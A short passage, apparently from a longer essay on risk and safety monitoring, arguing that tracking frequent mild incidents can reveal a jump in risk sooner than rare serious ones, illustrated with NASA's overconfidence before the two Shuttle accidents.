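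Milder, more common incidents can reveal a jump sooner. If they also tripled, from 100 to 300 a year, the expected number in two weeks would rise from about four to about twelve. The company would probably notice within a month. This works only if the mild incidents have the same causes as the serious ones, and if people treat them as warnings. Before the two Shuttle accidents, NASA knew that cold could make the boosters' O-ring seals fail and that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that NASA underestimated both dangers largely because earlier successes had made it overconfident.
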